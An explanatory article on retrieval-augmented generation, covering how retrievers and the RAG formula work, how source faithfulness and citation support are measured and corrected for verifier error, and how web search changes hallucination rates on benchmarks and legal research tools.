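# Retrieval, source faithfulness and citation accuracy in language models

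## What does it mean for a model to answer from sources?

A language model writes text by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. It can answer a factual question using information from two places. Its parametric memory is the information it can recall from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Retrieved context is text that a search step adds to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means generating an answer from the question together with this retrieved text. Search engines that put a written summary above their links use RAG, as do chat assistants that browse the web and company tools that answer from internal files. Most of these systems attach citations so that readers can check the answer.

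### What the weights leave out

Parametric memory is less reliable for facts that appear in few training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and over 55% when ten thousand did.

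Two checks suggest that models do worse on rare questions because they saw fewer relevant documents in training, and not simply because those questions are harder. First, people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, where the models did worst. Second, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training corpus, and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost many documents. The counting method is crude, since only a third of the matched documents in a hand-checked sample of 300 held enough information to answer the question. But errors in the counts would tend to weaken such a trend rather than create one.

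The likely cause is the training objective. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains it in terms of signal strength. Training adjusts the weights in the same direction thousands of times for a common fact, but makes only a few noisy adjustments for a rare one. For a rare fact, the model can often lower its training error more by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the right name, which would help explain why wrong answers about obscure people sound plausible. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found the same dependence using the subject's popularity instead of document counts.

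Larger models know more, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend in 2022 that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. That figure is extrapolated from models that are now outdated, so it isn't a reliable forecast. Newer work suggests that having trained on a document is a poor substitute for being able to look it up. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, then let them search either documents they hadn't been trained on or documents from their own training data. Searching the training documents still gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching new ones, though the share may differ in larger models.

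A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they don't contain more recent facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, shows that changing the text a model searches can update its answers without retraining. The researchers listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to search, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or 4%.

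### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, an engineer splits the documents into passages, because a prompt has limited room and a short passage is easier to match to a question than a whole article. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Splitting can remove context that a reader needs. If a chunk begins "He resigned the following year", the reader can't tell who resigned. Liu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, argued that such partial context causes errors in ranking, and had their system pick whole documents first and then passages within them. A simpler fix is to put the article's title at the start of each chunk.

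The next step is to build an index. For keyword search, the index lists the passages that contain each word. For vector search, a neural network called an encoder converts each passage in advance into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The index arranges these vectors so that a computer can find close matches to a question without comparing it to every passage.

The retriever, the component that ranks passages by relevance, has two main ways of scoring them. BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a score for each question word in the passage, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. It can't match "doctors' pay" to "physicians' salaries", but vector ranking can. One encoder turns the question into a vector, another does the same for the passage, and the relevance score is the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers).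 In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) report that vector ranking found the answer among the top 20 passages more often than BM25 did, by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Keyword ranking is still useful, though. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) found that the better method depends on whether the person asking already knows the answer. People who know it tend to repeat the source's wording, and BM25 was enough for their questions. Learned ranking did better by 6 to 19 points on questions from people who were looking for an answer. BM25 also did slightly better when Lewis and colleagues tested retrieval for checking factual claims, which are full of names. Many systems therefore run both methods and merge the results.

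The first ranking has to be fast, so many systems add a slower second one, in which a reranker compares the question with each of a few dozen candidates in more detail and reorders them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) uses a typical research set-up. BM25 picks 30 chunks, a neural reranker called ColBERT reorders them, and the top five go into the prompt with the question.

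The prompt also includes instructions. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses instructions to answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with one passage number, and reply "I don't know" if the passages fall short. The four models in the experiment differed widely in how they applied the last rule, declining between 15% and 52% of questions. The model then generates the answer token by token, as it would any other text.

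A model may write citations as part of its answer, like the passage numbers above. Alternatively, the system may search for pages that agree with the answer after the model has written it. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation found this second way cannot show where the answer came from, however well the page fits.

### The formula, with numbers

Lewis and colleagues wrote retrieval and generation as one sum:

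p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage. The term p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator writes y given the question and that passage. The exact version, which *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) had stated a few months earlier, sums over every document in the collection. The formula here uses ≈ because running the generator 21 million times per question is impractical, so in practice the sum keeps only the top few passages, on the assumption that the rest have weights near zero.

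A retriever might find two passages for the question "What is the tallest structure in the world?" Both passages here are invented. One, from a 1920s guidebook, reads, "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is the tallest structure in the world." The other, from a recent page, gives the Burj Khalifa in Dubai as the answer. The guidebook's wording is closer to the question, so in this example its inner-product score is 0.85 higher. The retriever turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.7 for the guidebook and 0.3 for the recent page.

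With the guidebook in its input, the generator writes "Eiffel Tower" with probability 0.6 and "Burj Khalifa" with 0.3, because its training text mostly named the Burj. With the recent page, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.95. Then:

- Eiffel Tower: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.426
- Burj Khalifa: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.495

The system answers "Burj Khalifa", although the retriever ranked the guidebook highest. If the retriever had given the guidebook a score of 0.9, the totals would be 0.542 and 0.365, and the system would give the other answer.

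The same sum lets the retriever learn without anyone labelling the right passage. Guu and colleagues showed that one step of training changes a passage's score in proportion to p(z|x) × [p(y|x,z)/p(y|x) − 1], where y is the correct answer. For the recent page that is 0.3 × (0.95/0.495 − 1), or about +0.276. For the guidebook it is 0.7 × (0.3/0.495 − 1), or about −0.276. Training thus raises the scores of passages that make the correct answer likelier than average and lowers the scores of those that make it less likely. Changing the passage encoder also makes the stored vectors out of date, so REALM rebuilt its index every several hundred training steps. RAG kept the passage encoder fixed and trained only the question encoder and the generator.

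The formula above assumes that one passage accounts for the whole answer. A second version in the 2020 paper, RAG-Token, sums over the passages at every token instead. Suppose an answer has two tokens and two passages have a weight of 0.5 each. One passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other passage does the opposite. Summing over whole answers gives 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Summing at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token can therefore combine passages to produce an answer that neither contains. This helped when Lewis and colleagues used it to write quiz clues about Hemingway, which drew on a different passage for each novel.

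Most later systems drop the explicit sum and put all the passages into one prompt, where the model processes them together. This is simpler and lets the model compare passages, but the calculation no longer includes a p(z|x) that shows how much each passage counted. Even in the original design, the model could answer from parametric memory alone. RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

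### Four ways for an answer to be right

Since an answer can come from either store, "it gave sources" can refer to several properties. Faithfulness (also called groundedness) means that the documents in the model's input support every claim in the text. Factual accuracy means that the claims are true, whether or not the documents support them. Citation support means that the cited source backs the statement that cites it. Citation faithfulness means that the model relied on the source it cites, instead of attaching it afterwards.

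The guidebook sentence is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the prompt contains that sentence and one page about painting the tower, which mentions neither its city nor its opening.

| Answer and citation | Faithfulness | Factual accuracy | Citation support | Citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in the world." Cites the guidebook, from which the model took it. | yes | no | yes | yes |
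| "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris." Cites the guidebook. | no | yes | no | no |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." Cites the page about painting. | yes | yes | no | no |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." Cites the guidebook, but the model recalled the year from its weights and matched a passage to it. | yes | yes | yes | no |

The claim about the tallest structure passes every test that only checks it against the documents, but it has been false since about 1930. The claim about Paris is true, but the system still failed because a reader who follows the link won't find the claim there. Some papers use "answer faithfulness" to mean citation support, so interpreting a "faithfulness" percentage requires checking what the researchers counted.

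The recalled 1889 is the hardest case to detect because its citation looks just like a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the document was among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. They call a failure of the third condition post-rationalization. To test for it, they added a short phrase from a model's answer to a different passage and asked again. Command R+, a model built for RAG, then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had previously rated that passage relevant but not cited it, and in 12% when the passage was random.

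Those rates leave out answers in which the phrase did not reappear. Khan and Bhuyan dropped that filter because the phrase reappears in 60–74% of answers even when nobody has planted it, and they compared each result with what the model cites without a planted phrase. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the citation moved in this way for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on a fourth drawn from the web. Three search agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning did no better. These rates are lower than the 57% for Command R+, but both the model and the phrases are different, so the drop is not evidence of progress. The test detects citations that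 follow matching words, but it does not show where an answer originated. Its results are good evidence that a citation is a weak record of which source the model used, but fall a little short of proving that the model ignored the right passage.

### How the machinery grew

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, a system that combines a search step with a neural reader. A keyword ranker picked five of about five million Wikipedia articles, and the reader marked the words that answered the question. The reader's answers matched the reference exactly 69.5% of the time when it was given the right paragraph, but only 27.1% of the time when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. The ranker caused only part of this drop, since it found an article containing the answer for 77.8% of questions. Even when given the right article, the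 reader matched the reference just 49.4% of the time, because it was misled by other sentences on the same topic. The questions also contributed to the drop, because they were written with a particular paragraph in mind and some were ambiguous without it.

DrQA's ranker could not be trained. ORQA, which Lee and colleagues built in 2019, had a retriever that could be trained from questions and answers alone. This training is difficult because wrong passages often contain the right answer string. For example, Alabama has seven districts, but a system asked for that number may find a page that lists Alabama among seven states that tax food in a certain way. The researchers therefore first removed sentences from their paragraphs and trained the retriever to find the paragraph each sentence came from. It had to match a sentence about outrunning predators to a paragraph about zebras, even though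 such a sentence often lacks the word "zebra".

REALM moved this learning into pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from raw text. The model had to fill in a missing word, such as the name of Britain's currency, and the retriever was trained to find passages that helped. REALM beat earlier systems by 4 to 16 points. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, reports later experiments which found that it still needed more training. Karpukhin and colleagues then showed with dense passage retrieval that none of this preparation was essential, since two encoders and a modest set of questions paired with passages were enough.

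These systems all copied their answers from a passage, whereas RAG wrote its own. On real Google queries, RAG matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the dense-retrieval system that copied its answers. An 11-billion-parameter model working from its weights alone scored 34.5%, though RAG's generator had only 400 million parameters. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by RAG and the other by the same generator without retrieval. They found RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced RETRO, which expanded the searchable collection from one encyclopedia to trillions of tokens. On certain datasets, RETRO equalled models with ten times as many parameters. Existing models could also be converted to use its retrieval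 method quickly, without being retrained from scratch.

Earlier systems searched with whatever words they received. WebGPT (2021) wrote its own queries and operated a text-only web browser. GopherCite (2022) still searched with the user's question, but it backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. ReAct (2022) prompted models to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching.

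Perplexity opened its answer engine in December 2022, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023. Both combined a chat model with live web results and linked sources. In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, which are generated summaries with links, above its ordinary search results in the United States, so people who had never chosen to use a chatbot began reading generated answers. Some of the first ones were badly wrong. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February 2025. A deep research agent runs many searches, reads the pages and writes a long cited report. The same year, researchers published Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, open models trained by reinforcement learning to search in several steps.

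*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, describes them as a loop. At each step the model chooses to search, reason, use another tool or stop. The results go into a working memory, which the next choice depends on. To answer "What else did the architect of the world's tallest structure design?", the system must first find the Burj Khalifa, then its architect, then the architect's other buildings. A single search on the original wording may well miss the page about those buildings, because nothing in the question resembles it.

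Both designs are in common use in 2026. Organisations that want quick, cheap answers from their own files still commonly run one search and generate one answer from it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini treat search as a tool that the model can call repeatedly or not at all, and their research modes make many calls. Mishra and colleagues describe the field as moving towards the loop, but their evidence is the research literature, and companies disclose little about which retrievers and rerankers their products use. An agent may write ten queries where DrQA had one, but each query still goes to an index, and a ranker still selects the few passages that the model reads.

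## How is support by a source measured?

The usual standard for whether a source supports a statement is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement s meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source. The source doesn't have to be right, so the old guidebook's claim about the Eiffel Tower passes.

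Many sentences need expanding before anyone can apply the test. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies, "He was 25 years old." The claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports that claim, although the reader has to subtract one date from the other.

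Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first read the answer without the source and decide whether they could understand it, because seeing the source would have let them work out who an unclear "he" was. The annotators then read the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the answer. An answer failed if it changed a small detail or left out important context. Annotators could also flag a source as unreadable, for example because its text was corrupted or only an expert could follow it. Flagged items did not count towards the score. In one set of dialogues, annotators flagged 4% to 8.5% of items.

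The test detects whether a model used its source. Small models that could see the document passed about 87% of the time, compared with 22–25% for the same kind of model without it. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88–92% of support judgements. They agreed less with two of the researchers, who discussed their own ratings before settling on a judgement. That agreement was 78% on conversational answers and 86% on news summaries. The researchers were stricter, for instance when a passage gave a surname and the answer gave a full name. A difference of a few points between two systems could therefore be due to who rated them. Human checking is also slow, taking practised annotators over a minute per conversational answer and over four minutes per summary.

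### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses an entailment model, which outputs 1 if the cited evidence implies the sentence from the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. The entailment model takes all the passages cited for a sentence as one combined input, so two passages can jointly support the sentence. A sentence with no citation scores 0.

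Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not superfluous. It is superfluous if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations together can.

Three short passages about George Harrison serve as an example. Passage A gives his birth date. Passage B says that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. Passage C says that he was the Beatles' lead guitarist.

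| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0 |
| No other Beatle had released a solo album before. | nothing | 0 | none to score |
| Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist. | C | 1 | C: 1 |

The first sentence needs both A and B for support, so both citations count. Removing C doesn't affect the support, so that citation doesn't count. Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/4 (75%). If the last sentence had cited A instead of C, recall would fall to 1/3 and precision to 2/4.

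The rule gives credit to both sources when a statement cites two good ones, since each supports it alone, but it handles partial support badly. Suppose the first sentence also cited a passage D, which says only that *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album. D supports part of the sentence, but A and B cover everything without it, so D scores 0. Human annotators gave credit in such cases, and by their labels about a third of the citations that ALCE marked irrelevant deserved credit. ALCE matched human judgements on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions.

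A system can also get high citation scores just by copying out the top passage and citing it. This scored 99.4% on both measures, which is why ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On one dataset, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half the apparent gain came from fitting the entailment model's mistakes, and this probably happens whenever a developer tunes a system against the verifier later used to grade it.

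ALCE's two measures are still in use. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to answers that cite multimodal documents as well as text.

### Atomic claims and the models that check them

A sentence can be half right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method splits an answer into atomic claims, checks each against a knowledge source, and calculates:

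score of an answer = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is its average score across answers, excluding refusals. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, uses the same two steps.

Splitting solves much of the partial-support problem but creates others. Each claim has to include its own context, because "He was 25" can't be checked alone. A trivial claim counts as much as a central one, and a model can raise its score by writing less. The method also assumes that the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues used biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. Even so, annotators marked a true claim about the writer Zamfir Arbore as unsupported because the fact was on a newspaper's Wikipedia page rather than his own. FActScore also doesn't measure citation support, because it checks claims against Wikipedia regardless of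 what the answer cites.

Three kinds of verifier are commonly used to check support. General entailment models take little compute, but they give a single yes or no and may miss support that is spread over many sentences. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024, is a small model built for checking claims against documents, and it can process about 2,000 tokens of evidence at once. A large language model prompted to act as judge is the most flexible, since it can be prompted to grade degrees of support, though Gao and colleagues got poor results when they used ChatGPT to detect partial support in 2023. None of the three can recover context that is missing from the claim or the passage. Unless there is a separate category for unreadable pages, all three also give a garbled download the same "not supported" label as a page that contradicts the claim.

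A verifier that judges individual claims more accurately can still give a less accurate overall score. Min and colleagues compared ChatGPT as a verifier with a combination built around a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. ChatGPT was more accurate claim by claim, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. It estimated that 47.6% of InstructGPT's claims and 65.1% of ChatGPT's own were supported, while people had found 42.5% and 58.3%. The Llama combination made more errors, but they largely cancelled out, giving 41.1% and 58.7%. On answers from Perplexity, the ChatGPT verifier was closer, giving 72.3% against the 71.5% people found, while the Llama combination gave 61.6%.

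### Does a good metric stay good on other data?

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on others. They used 1,610 pairs from AttributionBench, a 2024 collection drawn from four earlier datasets, which pairs generated claims with their cited evidence and a human label for support. The eight scorers ranged from simple word overlap (the share of distinct words that the claim and evidence have in common) to entailment models and MiniCheck. A scorer would count as portable if it stayed within the margin of error of the best scorer on all four datasets.

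The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows four of the eight scorers, plus Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model that the researchers tested as a judge on a smaller sample. BERTScore compares texts using the vectors that a neural network assigns to their tokens, and MNLI is the general entailment model's training data.

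| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI entailment | MiniCheck | Opus 4.8 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.731 |

None of the eight worked well across all the datasets. The MNLI model was the best of them on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where word overlap beat it by 0.27. Word overlap also beat MiniCheck on Stanford-GenSearch. These results are only a weak reason to use word overlap, because a sentence with one wrong year shares almost all its words with its source. On VitaminC, a separate set of short edited claims, word overlap scored 0.619, while the better entailment model scored 0.894.

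It is not clear why the MNLI model failed on LFQA. It may be unable to combine support from many sentences, since evidence in LFQA averages 321 words, against 103 in AttributedQA. But doubling the amount of text it could read didn't help. On HAGRID, a dataset with long answers and short quoted evidence, it was the best of the eight. Another entailment model scored 0.720 on LFQA, so the failure is specific to the MNLI model rather than common to all entailment models.

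Choosing a scorer by its record on other datasets also failed. Ding and colleagues took the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, where it fell short of the best available scorer by 0.172 on average. Always using MiniCheck would have fallen short by only 0.044, but this is clear only after seeing the results on all four datasets. The language-model judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about a hundred times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of its sampled items. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. On 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but each agreed much less with the human labels (about 0.47).

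This is one workshop paper on English data, and some of the differences it reports are not statistically significant, such as BERTScore's lead over MiniCheck on LFQA. The reversal between AttributedQA and LFQA is much too large to be noise, and in a second test on eight other datasets, several different scorers again came first. The audit concerns individual claims, so it doesn't show that a bad choice of scorer would change which system ranks higher. It is still a strong reason to check a verifier by hand on the data being evaluated before publishing a rate from it.

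### Correcting for the verifier's errors

A published rate needs a yes or no for every claim, so what matters is how often the verifier gets each answer wrong. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that it accepts. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The rate it reports is then:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

A verifier's errors bias the support rate it measures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which means it accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones. If a system's true support rate is 40%, the measured rate is 0.36 + 0.18 = 54%. If the true rate is 95%, the measured rate is 0.855 + 0.015 = 87%. The measured rate is too high for any system with a true rate below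 75% and too low for any system above that, so a true gap of 55 percentage points between these two systems is measured as 33.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true ≈ (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In ALCE, Gao and colleagues also had people label the same kind of output, so the correction can be checked against human judgment. Their verifier caught 82.3% of insufficient citations, which is its specificity, and their other accuracy figures imply a sensitivity of about 87%. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 52.8% according to the verifier. The correction gives (0.528 + 0.823 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.823 − 1) = 0.351 / 0.693, or 50.6%, close to the 50.8% found by human labelers.

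The same error rates produce badly wrong corrections elsewhere in the paper. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the verifier scored ChatGPT at 75.3% and people scored it at 74.7%, but the corrected score is 83%. On ELI5, the verifier scored Vicuna, a weaker model, at 13.6% and people scored it at 13.4%, but the corrected score is −6%. This is probably because the error rates are averages over several models and both datasets, and the verifier's errors differ between them. Uncited sentences may add to the problem, since they automatically score 0 and the verifier can't misjudge them.

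Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this failure using judges that marked exam answers. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better than chance the judge is. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates, and in one comparison the correction ranked the worse model ahead with high confidence. The remedy is to label a sample of each system's own output by hand. In Lee and colleagues' example, where the observed rate is 30%, about 200 labelled items reduce the margin of error to roughly 5 points either way.

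The error rates must also use the same unit as the published rate, so a sensitivity measured per claim can't correct a rate counted per answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no faults in a batch of conversations, though it was known to miss most faults. The formula can't recover the true rate from that zero, so finding it requires human labels.

### One answer, several rates

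Even with a perfect verifier, two published rates may count different things. The Harrison answer above scores anywhere from 0% to 100%:

| What the researcher counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole answers, which fail if any part lacks support (as in AIS) | 0% |
| Sentences, with uncited ones failing (as in ALCE) | 67% |
| Atomic claims, splitting the first sentence into his age and the album's place in his career | 75% |
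| Cited sentences only | 100% |
| Atomic claims checked against an encyclopedia that confirms the second sentence | 100% |

Published results also vary with the scoring rule. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a citation precision for GPT-3.5 of 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under the researchers' own, with the same set-up. F1, which combines recall and precision into one number, can hide differences between methods. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), two ways of adding citations to Llama's answers have F1 scores of 59.7 and 59.8. The first has higher recall (61.4 against 54.8), which suits a reader who wants every sentence backed. The second has higher precision (65.9 against 58.1), which suits a reader who dislikes useless citations.

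The choice of evidence matters as much as the choice of unit. ALCE checks a sentence against a 100-word passage, but commercial search assistants usually cite a whole web page, which contains far more text that could support the sentence. Researchers who check live pages also have to decide how to count those that won't load. If 72 of 100 citations support their sentences and 10 lead to pages that won't load, the support rate is 72% when those 10 count as failures and 80% when they are left out.

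## Does search make answers more accurate?

Search helps most with published facts that the model hasn't memorised. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one agreed answer each, GPT-5-thinking has an accuracy of 55% without web access, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025). *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model reaches 95.1% with search. About 3% of SimpleQA's items contain errors, so there is almost no room left for improvement.

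Search adds little when the model already knows the material. LongFact, another benchmark, asks for long answers on well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on it without search. Because the best models now do so well on both tests, the researchers built a harder one.

### The same model with and without search

HalluHard starts from 950 questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a court should hear a witness who says that the accused had planned to be a thousand miles away on the day of the crime. After the model answers, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three rounds. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

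For law, research and medicine, the judge samples up to five claims from each answer and checks each one in two ways. The cited work must exist and match the details given, and its text must support the whole claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For coding, a whole answer fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with the human labels 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two human annotators agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same two questions.

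Fan and colleagues ran two models both ways. These are the hallucination rates, in percent:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking alone | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

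Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking, with the largest gains on research and medical questions. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Opus 4.5 on coding, but both rises are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's legal rate without search also varied between 25.7% and 33.5% when researchers changed only the amount of reasoning, so the safest reading is that search made no clear difference in either case.

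These rates count a true claim as a failure if its citation gives the wrong year or its source supports only half of it, so they don't measure how often the models' statements are false. Without search, a model must recall the whole reference from its weights, so some of the improvement could come from better references rather than better claims. Fan and colleagues report reference failures separately for the research questions, which allows a rough check. With search, these failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting them from the totals in the table leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. As a share of all claims with a correct reference, these fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. So search also improved the match between claim and source,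 but much more for Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5.2-thinking.

The difference between the two models may come from what they could read. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. GPT-5.2 found research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. In one failed claim, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

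In the three-round conversations, hallucination rates rose in later rounds for law, research and medicine, because the model's input then included its own earlier answers. When seven models answered research questions without search, they repeated between 4% and 20% of their incorrect first-round references in later rounds. In coding, hallucination rates fell in later rounds, probably because those conversations narrow from "build this" to "fix this function".

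Both models date from late 2025 and now have successors, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. Search also helps only partly when a model checks text instead of writing it. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual passages and asked models to find them. Web access improved detection but did not solve the problem.

### Legal research tools

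Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from an earlier Stanford study of commercial products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, all of which search legal databases before answering. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

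By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The order changes for the share of answers that were both correct and properly supported, which was 65% for Lexis+ AI, 49% for GPT-4, 42% for Westlaw's tool and only about 20% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI scored so low mostly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. A tool can therefore lower its hallucination rate by answering less. This comparison also isolates the effect of search less well than HalluHard's, because each product had its own model and instructions as well as its own search. All the products have changed since the tests in 2024.

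One of the errors shows why search can help so little with legal questions. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* does set out that test, so the answer matches its source but is still wrong. To avoid this mistake, a system has to identify which of two relevant cases still applies, which it can't do from their wording or topic.

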